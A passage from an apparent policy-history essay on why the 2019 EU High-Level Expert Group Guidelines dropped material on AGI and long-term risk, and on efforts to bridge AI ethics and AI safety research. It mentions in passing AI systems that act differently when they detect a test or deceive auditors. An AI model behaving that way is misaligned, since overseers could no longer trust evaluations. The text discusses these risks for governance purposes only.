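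The most direct evidence comes from Smuha, the group's coordinator, who writes that no point caused as much discussion as AGI and artificial moral agents. Members debated them until the last hour of the last meeting before they adopted the Guidelines. Members widely accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but disagreed about whether these two were such risks. This matches the final text, which keeps the general advice about long-term risks but puts the examples in a footnote.

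Low probability cannot fully explain the omission. Thomas Metzinger, who wanted the subsection, conceded to Klöver and Fanta that its scenarios were very unlikely, and the draft called them speculative. The two sides may have disagreed less about the probability than about how to respond to it. One member could consider a small chance of extinction a good reason to fund research, while another could think the estimate was too weak to publish.

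Some opponents may also have worried about looking foolish. Smuha writes that AI ethics was once "a rather obscure field of study for sci-fi loving philosophers", and people who had just won it a serious audience might not have wanted a passage on conscious machines. This is a guess about their motives, since they would have made the same edits if they simply didn't believe in the longer-term risks.

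The subject returned in the European Union's 2025 code of practice, which requires companies that follow it to always assess four risks, including loss of control. European institutions had the same tradition of human rights as in 2019 and still faced industry lobbying, but AI had become far more capable. The comparison is imperfect because the code is for companies that build the most capable models, while the Guidelines were for everyone who develops or uses AI.

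Artificial consciousness followed a similar course. In *Applied ethics* (2025), Metzinger writes that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" still dismissed it when the Guidelines came out, and that "now it is everywhere". He lost the argument, so he is hardly neutral, but he is right that the subject has become more respectable.

### Guidance for people who use AI

A hospital that buys software for reading X-rays needs to know whose scans the developers trained it on and who can overrule it, but it can do nothing about recursive self-improvement. If this is why drafters left the subject out, we would expect documents for ordinary users of AI to omit it and the exceptions to come from organisations with a different role. The many codes for a single profession or industry fit the first part of this prediction. OpenAI's Charter fits the second, since building AGI was the company's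 purpose.

The European Commission wanted practical guidance from the start. According to its *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), officials told the HLEG that its ethical framework "must not be overambitious or theoretical". The members broadly agreed, and one suggestion was to use a single sheet of A4 to explain how to apply the guidelines.

In September 2018 the group held a workshop on five themes: trusted AI, transparency and accountability, use by industry, example cases, and infrastructure. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) records a proposal to divide AI into four types that might need specific recommendations. The types were internet AI, business AI, "sense AI" such as facial recognition, and autonomous systems, with no category for AGI.

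The technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE (2019) welcomed the finished Guidelines, saying that companies and governments needed "concrete and pragmatic guidance". The last chapter of the Guidelines lists questions for developers and users to ask about their own systems. Asking whether a later generation of the system might lose its alignment with human values would have been useful to a few laboratories but would have confused almost everyone else.

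But the group's purpose did not change between December 2018, when it published the longer-term subsection, and April 2019, by which time it had cut the subsection down. It also kept its passage on lethal autonomous weapons, which is no more useful to a hospital than a passage on AGI. If the group had been removing whatever its readers could not apply, it would have removed the weapons passage too.

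The Commission did not rule out the long term either. When somebody at the first meeting asked how to handle AI's progress over time, officials replied that it was important to examine both short and long time scales. They then talked about "sandboxes" where people could test AI, so by "long" they may have meant a few years. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* gives the group's other task as "mid- and long-term policy recommendations", which is similarly ambiguous.

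Purpose works better as an explanation for IEEE. IEEE dropped its chapters on weapons and mixed reality along with the one on AGI, as one would expect if the editors were narrowing the book's scope.

### Who was on the committees

If it mattered who drafted a document, the longer-term items should have done best where at least one drafter cared about them. The documents with a known drafting history fit this pattern fairly well.

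| Document | Drafters with a known interest in the longer-term items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE guidance, first two versions | Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah, who chaired the AGI committee | A full chapter |
| Beijing AI Principles | Yi Zeng, who had recently recommended planning for AGI | A clause on long-term planning |
| HLEG Guidelines | Metzinger and Jaan Tallinn, with advice from two CSER researchers | A paragraph and a disputed footnote |
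| AI4People | Francesca Rossi, an Asilomar organiser | Fragments within broader principles |

Four cases are too few to prove much, and cause and effect may run the other way, because an organisation that wants a chapter on AGI will look for people to write it. Rossi's case also shows the limits of counting people, since she worked for IBM and was not simply a representative of the catastrophic-risk agenda.

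Tallinn, Metzinger and Rossi, who worried about catastrophe, were among the 44 members at the HLEG's first meeting. They were not formally outvoted. Smuha explains that the group had to adopt its documents by consensus and would vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, so Tallinn and Metzinger accepted the weakened text like everyone else.

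Consensus gave a lot of power to anyone prepared to walk out. At Asilomar, 16 opponents out of 156 could have blocked a principle, while in Brussels one or two prominent members could threaten the whole document's reputation by leaving. Metzinger and Tallinn could have made the same threat to save the subsection. Perhaps they cared more about getting the Guidelines published or doubted the threat would work.

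The timetable probably also helped opponents of the longer-term items. The Commission had given 52 people nine months to write the Guidelines while they also worked on a second report. If members are still arguing close to the deadline, a footnote recording their disagreement is much easier to finish than a page explaining why a self-improving machine might be dangerous.

Membership therefore explains how a disagreement turned into a particular text, but explaining why the opponents objected still requires knowing what they believed about AGI.

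### Principles borrowed from medicine and human rights

The HLEG's draft gives one example of deriving a rule from a right. Human dignity means that every person has value, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, and they therefore need enough information to give informed consent. This reasoning works well for a patient or a defendant with a COMPAS score, but it is harder to apply to Principle 21, which requires efforts to reduce catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.

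The table tries to place Principle 21 under each of the four principles of medical ethics that AI4People borrowed.

| Medical principle | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence (do good) | Preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone | How much to spend on a danger that may never arrive |
| Non-maleficence (do no harm) | Extinction would be an enormous harm | What to do about a small chance of it |
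| Autonomy | People should choose which risks they run | How 8 billion people could consent |
| Justice | A company's owners gain while everybody bears the risk | The size of the loss, since a disaster that kills everyone treats people equally |

Non-maleficence does not settle how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, though it seems the natural category for the longer-term items. A surgeon can perform an operation with a 1% chance of killing the patient without breaking the rule, because the patient expects to benefit and has agreed to the risk. If an AI project with a 1% chance of killing everyone needed each person's consent, a single refusal would stop it. Without that requirement, somebody would need another way to decide how much risk is acceptable. One way is to calculate expected impact, as in Principle 21, but that calculation is not part of "do no harm".

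The fit is poor but not hopeless. Doctors routinely weigh risks against benefits, and public health officials prepare for epidemics that may never come. Human rights law can also protect people whom nobody can name in advance. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life after officials failed to act on an expert report about the danger of a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, and an explosion there killed people living nearby. But that was a known hazard with an obvious remedy, and people who will never be born because of extinction cannot bring a case.

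The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence seems to have run into this difficulty. It defined non-maleficence largely in terms of harm to individuals and vulnerable groups. It defended its draft's subsection on the distant future by appealing to "a risk-assessment approach" and the ethics of risk instead of its five principles. Even that approach did not lead to the calculation in Principle 21, because the group thought nobody could compute the probability of such rare events.

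If this explanation is right, longer-term items should fare badly when drafters sort them into the borrowed categories. AI4People, by Floridi and his colleagues, is good evidence for this. It fits Principle 19 into its categories only by changing the principle's meaning, and it doesn't mention Principle 21 separately.

The HLEG is weaker evidence, because its draft already had both the borrowed principles and the longer-term subsection, so the framework did not force the group to remove anything. The group did cut the framework from five principles to four before April by dropping beneficence, where AI4People had put Principle 23. Smuha names beneficence and AGI among the most controversial points. She also calls the choice to build on fundamental rights an important step towards common ground. A member who wanted to keep the longer-term concerns therefore had to argue for them in terms that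 suited other subjects better.

### What companies wanted

Companies had reason to oppose red lines, which would have closed markets to them. Metzinger thought the Guidelines served an investment strategy. In the article reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he writes that "Trustworthy AI" was really about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations".

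The longer-term subsection would have cost companies almost nothing, because it did not forbid any product. If companies were defending their profits, they would have fought hard over facial recognition and scoring and cared much less about artificial consciousness.

Smuha's account supports this. She writes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the divisions between members "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". She had coordinated the process, so she had some reason to defend it. But Klöver and Fanta, whose article is highly critical of industry, name two academics as the main opponents of the subsection. The agreement between the two accounts is more convincing because the writers have such different sympathies.

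Klöver and Fanta add that Floridi had recently been due to serve on Google's ethics advisory board, so the line between academia and industry was not entirely clear. But he had published his doubts about AGI three years earlier, and they are a simpler explanation for his objection.

Commercial interest may have affected the tone. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, told the HLEG that existing laws and market pressure were likely to make harms from AI "vastly less than portrayed". It wanted the group to acknowledge more clearly where concerns were "merely speculative". Moving the concerns to a closing section, after a list of AI's benefits, would have pleased anyone who agreed. Smuha confirms that some people found the draft too negative and others too optimistic.

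A company like IBM, which sold AI to banks and hospitals, would want to reassure them that the AI would never act on its own, and IBM's scientists may sincerely have believed this. OpenAI's Charter, which is all about AGI, is an apparent exception among the ten industry documents collected by Zeng and colleagues. But OpenAI still described itself as a non-profit research company, so it is a poor test of what ordinary businesses wanted.

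The commercial explanation is also too flexible. Blue and Hogan argue that talk of future catastrophe helps companies by distracting people from the harms of current products. If so, the companies in Brussels should have wanted the Guidelines to include more about AGI. Critics can't use commercial interest to explain both why the longer-term items appeared at Asilomar and why they faded from the Guidelines, unless they show that the companies' interests had changed.

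### A subject with its own institutes

The longer-term items may have been dropped from general ethics documents because other documents could cover them. If so, we would expect the people concerned with catastrophe to have put their effort into separate documents and stopped asking for space in general ones. This could have happened without anyone needing to refute their views.

The last part is true of the HLEG, whose final guidelines record disbelief in a footnote but give no argument against the draft's reasons for worrying about self-improving AI. The 2023 extinction statement also fits, because it addresses only one risk and doesn't mention privacy or discrimination.

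Separate institutions for catastrophic risk don't easily explain why the longer-term items fell out, because FLI, CSER and Open Philanthropy's programme on global catastrophic risks all existed before January 2017 and did not prevent a joint list at Asilomar. People from these circles also kept working inside the ethics projects, at IEEE until it dropped the AGI chapter and at the HLEG until the end.

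The HLEG had asked for comments on the longer-term subsection, but the summary of CSER's *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group* (2019) does not mention AGI. It covers methods such as learning from cybersecurity specialists, exploring different models of openness and promoting a culture of responsibility. This is one hint that CSER had other priorities. It may have thought that practical measures would do more good than a contested paragraph, since better security would help against both ordinary misuse and later dangers.

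Separate institutions probably made the loss easier to accept and harder to reverse. Someone who lost the argument in Brussels could return to an institute where colleagues took the subject seriously, so they had less reason to keep arguing for a footnote.

### What participants could still settle

The decisive HLEG meeting took place on 18 and 19 March 2019. On the second day, Metzinger's slides for the European Parliament already listed AGI among the unsolved issues, so he seems to have expected to lose. Minutes could show when members agreed on the footnote but might not show who wanted it or why, since the minutes of the first meeting record most comments without naming the speaker.

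The drafts from between December and March would be more useful, especially with members' comments. They could show whether the examples were cut because of a specific objection or just to shorten the text. The comments could also help to test the commercial explanation, by showing whether company members marked up the passages on AGI as heavily as those on red lines.

Only Floridi and Virginia Dignum can confirm whether they threatened to leave and explain what they objected to. They could say whether they thought AGI was too improbable to matter, or thought it might matter but feared that including it would discredit everything else. Tallinn could explain why he signed.

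Nobody raised AGI during the drafting of most other documents, so there was no dispute to record. Only interviews could show whether the drafters had considered AGI and dismissed it or had never thought of it. Those interviews would take place years later, and people who have since watched AI improve may remember being less sceptical than they were.

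## Can one document serve both agendas?

One document can serve both agendas where each side has its own reason to want the same rule. It is much less useful for deciding which problems should get money and attention, because the two sides compete for both. Researchers who tried to reconcile the agendas after the Asilomar conference mostly looked for shared rules and research, while the objections to joining them are largely about priorities.

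### Looking for a common cause

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) was an early attempt to bring the two sides together. Seth Baum, who works on global catastrophic risk, called them "presentists" and "futurists". In his account, presentists prefer problems they can observe, and AI researchers among them fear losing respectability if they speculate. Many futurists reason that if all lives count equally, including future ones, a danger to all of them outweighs almost anything happening now. Baum saw an irony here, because people who object to racial bias in risk scores also appeal to equality.

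Baum proposed a different dividing line, between "societalists", who want people to develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. In 2016, Kate Crawford wrote in The New York Times that worrying about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum rewrote the passage to say that celebrating AI as an intellectual triumph was the distraction.

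Asilomar Principle 1 makes almost the same distinction when it contrasts "beneficial" with "undirected" intelligence. Bartosch and colleagues had complained that these are not opposites, but the contrast makes more sense as a choice between Baum's two camps. But few people at a conference on beneficial AI would have called themselves intellectualists, so agreeing to oppose that camp resolved little disagreement among them.

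Baum suggested three activities that both sides could support. The first is persuading AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, starting with current systems, because that habit may last until more advanced systems arrive. The second is technical research on preventing unintended harm, which can apply to weak and powerful systems alike. The third is policy, since officials who regulate today's AI gain experience they will need later.

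He also thought that general wording could help a policy outlast changes in technology, and gave the example "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". This is a fair defence of Asilomar's broad language, but a regulator enforcing that sentence would first have to decide which design was more beneficial, and people disagree about that.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) appeal more to each side's self-interest. They argue that people worried about the distant future should care about current policies and collaborations because these could affect what happens later, and that people working on immediate problems could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

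If courts let a company keep the workings of a risk score such as COMPAS secret, the makers of much more powerful systems can later cite that precedent. Principle 8 could help the catastrophic-risk agenda by preventing such a precedent, even though it covers only courts. But early rules could also hurt that agenda if lawmakers wrote them for simple scoring software and later applied them to systems that could deceive an auditor.

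### Four dimensions instead of two labels

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the problem. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they point out that people use the labels to mean several things at once, and they separate these meanings into four dimensions. An issue can fall anywhere between the extremes of each. The table places two Asilomar principles along these dimensions.

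| Dimension | Principle 12: control over personal data | Principle 21: catastrophic and existential risks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | Systems already in use | Mostly far more advanced systems |
| Impacts: how far ahead are the effects? | Immediate, though lost privacy may be hard to regain | Possibly distant, and permanent if humanity dies out |
| Certainty: how well do people understand the problem? | Fairly well | Poorly |
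| Extremity: how large is the harm? | Usually limited for each person, but spread over many people | Up to the death of everyone |

The two principles differ widely in certainty and extremity, but less in how far into the future their impacts could reach. A privacy rule for software already in use could shape what companies know about people for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect the long-lasting effects of current AI because neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes them well. The Asilomar list has the same weakness, since all of its "Longer-term Issues" concern advanced AI.

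Separating the dimensions can also clear up misunderstandings. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Similarly, a note that Principle 19 was not a prediction about timing would have answered Dan Weld's complaint that it hinted at imminent superhuman AI.

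Other disagreements would remain however the issues were labelled. Andrew Ng, who spoke at Asilomar, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He doubted that anyone could work productively on a problem so far from anything people had seen. Someone who believes we owe most to the worst-off may work on discrimination however likely extinction is. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that researchers state such beliefs openly. That should make arguments more honest, but it may also make it harder to get 90% of voters to agree.

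### Agreeing on a rule and leaving the reasons open

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, accept that the disagreement will last and suggest working around it. They borrow the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from law, where the American scholar Cass Sunstein developed it. People can agree to protect an endangered species, for example, although one feels a duty to nature, another wants stable ecosystems and a third hopes for new medicines. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

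1. Researchers disagree about which dangers of AI matter most, and are unlikely to settle this soon.
2. Society needs policies on AI now, so waiting for them to agree has a cost.
3. Some policies would help with the problems that each side cares about.
4. The two sides can therefore work together on those policies while keeping their own reasons.

Outside audits of AI systems are a good candidate for a demand that both agendas could share. An ethics researcher may want auditors to look for unequal error rates like those of COMPAS, and a safety researcher may want them to check whether a system behaves differently when it detects a test. Both can ask for a law that gives auditors access, even if neither adopts the other's priorities.

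At Asilomar, FLI sought agreement on principles without requiring agreement on the reasons for them, so people who disagreed about superintelligence could defend the list in public without pretending to share a view of the future. If FLI had insisted on common reasons, it would probably have got a much shorter list or none.

But Sunstein distinguished between two kinds of incomplete agreement. People may agree on what to do in a particular case and disagree about why. Or they may agree on a general principle and disagree about what it requires, as when everyone condemns murder but not everyone thinks abortion is murder. The biologists of 1975 mostly agreed on particular measures, but most of the Asilomar Principles are general statements, so the disagreement returns when people apply them. Stix and Maas treat incompletely theorized agreements as a stopgap, warn that they can be brittle, and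 regard vague principles as the worst case.

Suppose a company that accepts all 23 principles asks whether to publish the weights of its new model, the numbers that let anyone run it. An ethics researcher might say yes, so that outsiders can study the model's biases and hold the company to account. A safety researcher might say no, because the company could never take the weights back from criminals. Principle 4 favours openness among researchers and Principle 6 favours security, and neither takes priority. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found a similar difference in published research. Ethics papers on governance tend to treat open-weight models as a question of liability and accountability, while safety papers study them mainly for the risk of misuse.

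Money causes a different difficulty, because a grant for one project leaves less for the rest, while adding a principle to a list takes nothing away from the others. Suppose the two camps have $10 million and each has a favourite project that could use all of it. Spending the money on a joint project, such as better tools for auditors, would give each camp a share *s* of the value it would get from fully funding its favourite. If value rises in proportion to spending, splitting the budget between the two favourites would give each camp half of that value, so both do better with the joint project whenever *s* is greater than 0.5.

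If *s* is 0.7, each camp gets 70% from the joint project and 50% from a split. But a camp that controls the whole budget can get 100% by funding its own favourite, so it has no selfish reason to share. Joint work is easiest when neither side holds all the money. At Asilomar, the organisers and main donors came from the catastrophic-risk side, which gave the other side some reason to wonder who would decide what happened next.

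### Does one danger crowd out the other?

The best-known objection to joining the agendas is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. Its supporters say that work on unlikely disasters uses up talent and funding while marginalised groups wait for justice. Roytburg and Miller pair it with a complaint from engineers, who find it hard to turn broad calls for justice or inclusivity into changes to a model.

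In 2023 *Nature* adopted the distraction argument in an editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday". Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of CSER, and Matthew Connelly replied in a letter to the journal, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023), that governance has to deal with both kinds of risk. In a longer paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price writes that focusing on either kind alone would be like "tying one hand behind our back". He adds that limited budgets make a joint approach more attractive, because it reduces inefficient specialisation.

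Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests the much stricter standard of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights.

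A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths among people now alive. That is a reasonable threshold for taking a danger seriously, but the comparison with flying is loose. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and it is unclear whether the AI equivalent of a flight is one new model, one year or the whole future of the technology. The slogan also doesn't specify how much of a budget should go to the danger once people take it seriously.

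Price's argument about governance is stronger. A government can prepare for floods and still prevent burglary. But it does so through separate laws and agencies, so his argument shows only that a legal system should cover both kinds of risk, not that a single list of principles should.

Experiments can partly answer whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly Americans. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different risks. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on average ratings.

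| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for testing many hypotheses.

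The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about immediate harms. The only result that suggested distraction, the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. People also rated immediate harms higher than existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing people's alertness to present problems.

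This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading Principle 21 would make someone care less about Principle 12. But no group read about both kinds of danger together, as readers of the Asilomar list do. The participants also had no budget to divide, so they could worry about everything at once. A foundation with one grant left, or a legislator with time for one bill, has to choose, and Weld and Crawford mostly feared this competition for limited money and time.

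A message test with 1,063 respondents suggests that campaigners on catastrophic risk may need the ethics agenda more than ethicists need theirs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for advocacy groups, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, a joint document gives campaigners against extinction a larger audience. It may also make ethicists suspect that their subjects were included to draw people towards the extinction campaign, which is close to how Scott Alexander described the Asilomar programme.

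### Disagreements about evidence and power

The two sides disagree about more than timing and probability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe arguments over what counts as evidence, with probability estimates on one side and accounts of how institutions cause harm on the other. People also argue about who counts as a serious researcher and how financial power shapes the debate. People cannot reach an incompletely theorized agreement if they think the other side's reasons themselves cause harm. The *Stochastic Parrots* researchers thought this about the reasons in FLI's 2023 pause letter.

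*Whose Safety?* (2026) offers evidence that the two fields differ about whose harm counts. None of the 2,182 AI safety papers it surveys names Black communities. Most of the abstracts describe what a model does, such as producing a forbidden answer, and 37% frame no harm at all. Work on bias against Black people in health care, hiring and speech recognition mostly appears as ethics research.

Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk. That is too few to have crowded Black communities out of this literature, although fear of extinction may still have influenced which technical problems the field chose. A paper can also help people without naming them, for example by making speech recognition more reliable for everyone. But naming groups can reveal unequal harm. The racial gap in false alarms from Broward County's risk scores became visible only when ProPublica compared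 Black and white defendants.

Asilomar's drafters could have dealt with part of this problem without changing the longer-term principles. A principle requiring developers to have someone check who is harmed by a system's errors would have applied both to COMPAS and to a powerful system whose accidents mainly harmed one country. It would not have settled who should do the checking, which is where the disagreement about power begins.

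Some people on the safety side think the conflict is mostly unnecessary. Olle Häggström, who worked with Thomas Metzinger on passages for the European Guidelines, argues in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) that the conflict rests largely on misunderstandings. He wants the two fields to join forces against accelerationists, who favour building AI as fast as possible. Etzioni's misreading of Bostrom fits this view. The findings of *Whose Safety?* fit it less well, because misunderstanding the other side doesn't explain why safety papers leave out a group of people. A shared opponent is also a better basis for a campaign against a particular bill or company than for a list of 23 principles, most of which have nothing to do with how fast AI is built.

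### How rarely the two sides work together

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers with whom. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed authors whose keywords all came from one field as safety or ethics authors, and the rest as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

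That figure probably overstates the gap. Mixed authors made up 51% of the network, yet the published percentages for safety (73.5%), ethics (68.2%) and both together (83.1%) are consistent only if every collaboration counted was between authors classed as either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have excluded the mixed authors from this calculation or assigned them to a side. If they excluded them, random pairing among the remaining authors would have kept about half of collaborations within one field. The reported 83.1% is still much higher, but it would cover less than half of the network.

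Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 86.4%, so this dependence on a few authors is mostly a feature of the network as a whole. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

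Co-authorship is also a demanding test, since people can sign the same principles without ever writing a paper together, as many did at Asilomar. The data begin three years after the conference, so they cannot show whether the principles brought anyone closer. They do suggest that organisers drafting a document now would need to deliberately invite people from both fields, because ordinary research contacts would bring in too few from the other side.

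Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half from each field, and had a language model score how directly each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined their concerns. They could classify 3,536 of them:

| Type of paper | Number | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
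| Disengagement: hardly addresses the other field | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: puts both sets of concerns side by side | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: faces the disagreements and works on a shared problem | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation: rejects the other field's framing | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement, the first row, as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring also puts a paper there if its subject has nothing to do with the other field. Someone who studies noisy sensors and never mentions racial bias is not refusing to discuss it. The smaller categories are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers and the model initially agreed at only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers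 read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the second comparison was not independent.

Papers that combine the two agendas are rare, even with a generous margin for error. Baum had hoped that researchers who cared about current harms would take up long-term ones as AI advanced, but the ethics papers show little sign of this.

The papers that do engage closely often discuss value alignment, the subject of Asilomar's Principle 10. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers covered moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. A bridging paper might examine a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, and consider whose preferences it should use. A confrontational one might argue that nobody can combine conflicting values into a single target. Both raise the question that Patrick Lin noticed the Asilomar participants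 avoiding. Principle 10 joined the agendas more neatly than any other principle in 2017, partly because it left out this question, which researchers now argue about.

By these definitions, the Asilomar list as a whole is closest to compartmentalized coexistence. It puts most of the longer-term items under a separate heading and does not explain how a rule in one section affects a rule in another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think merging the two communities may be neither possible nor desirable, since separate groups can pursue different ideas. They recommend starting with problems both communities already study, including opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

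Roytburg and Miller suggest a concrete test in which a model has to resist attempts to get around its safety rules and also treat different groups fairly. A document could require developers to pass this test before releasing a model, which would be much easier to check than "commensurate care". Its drafters would still have to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions across groups, and decide what to do with a model that passed only half of the test.
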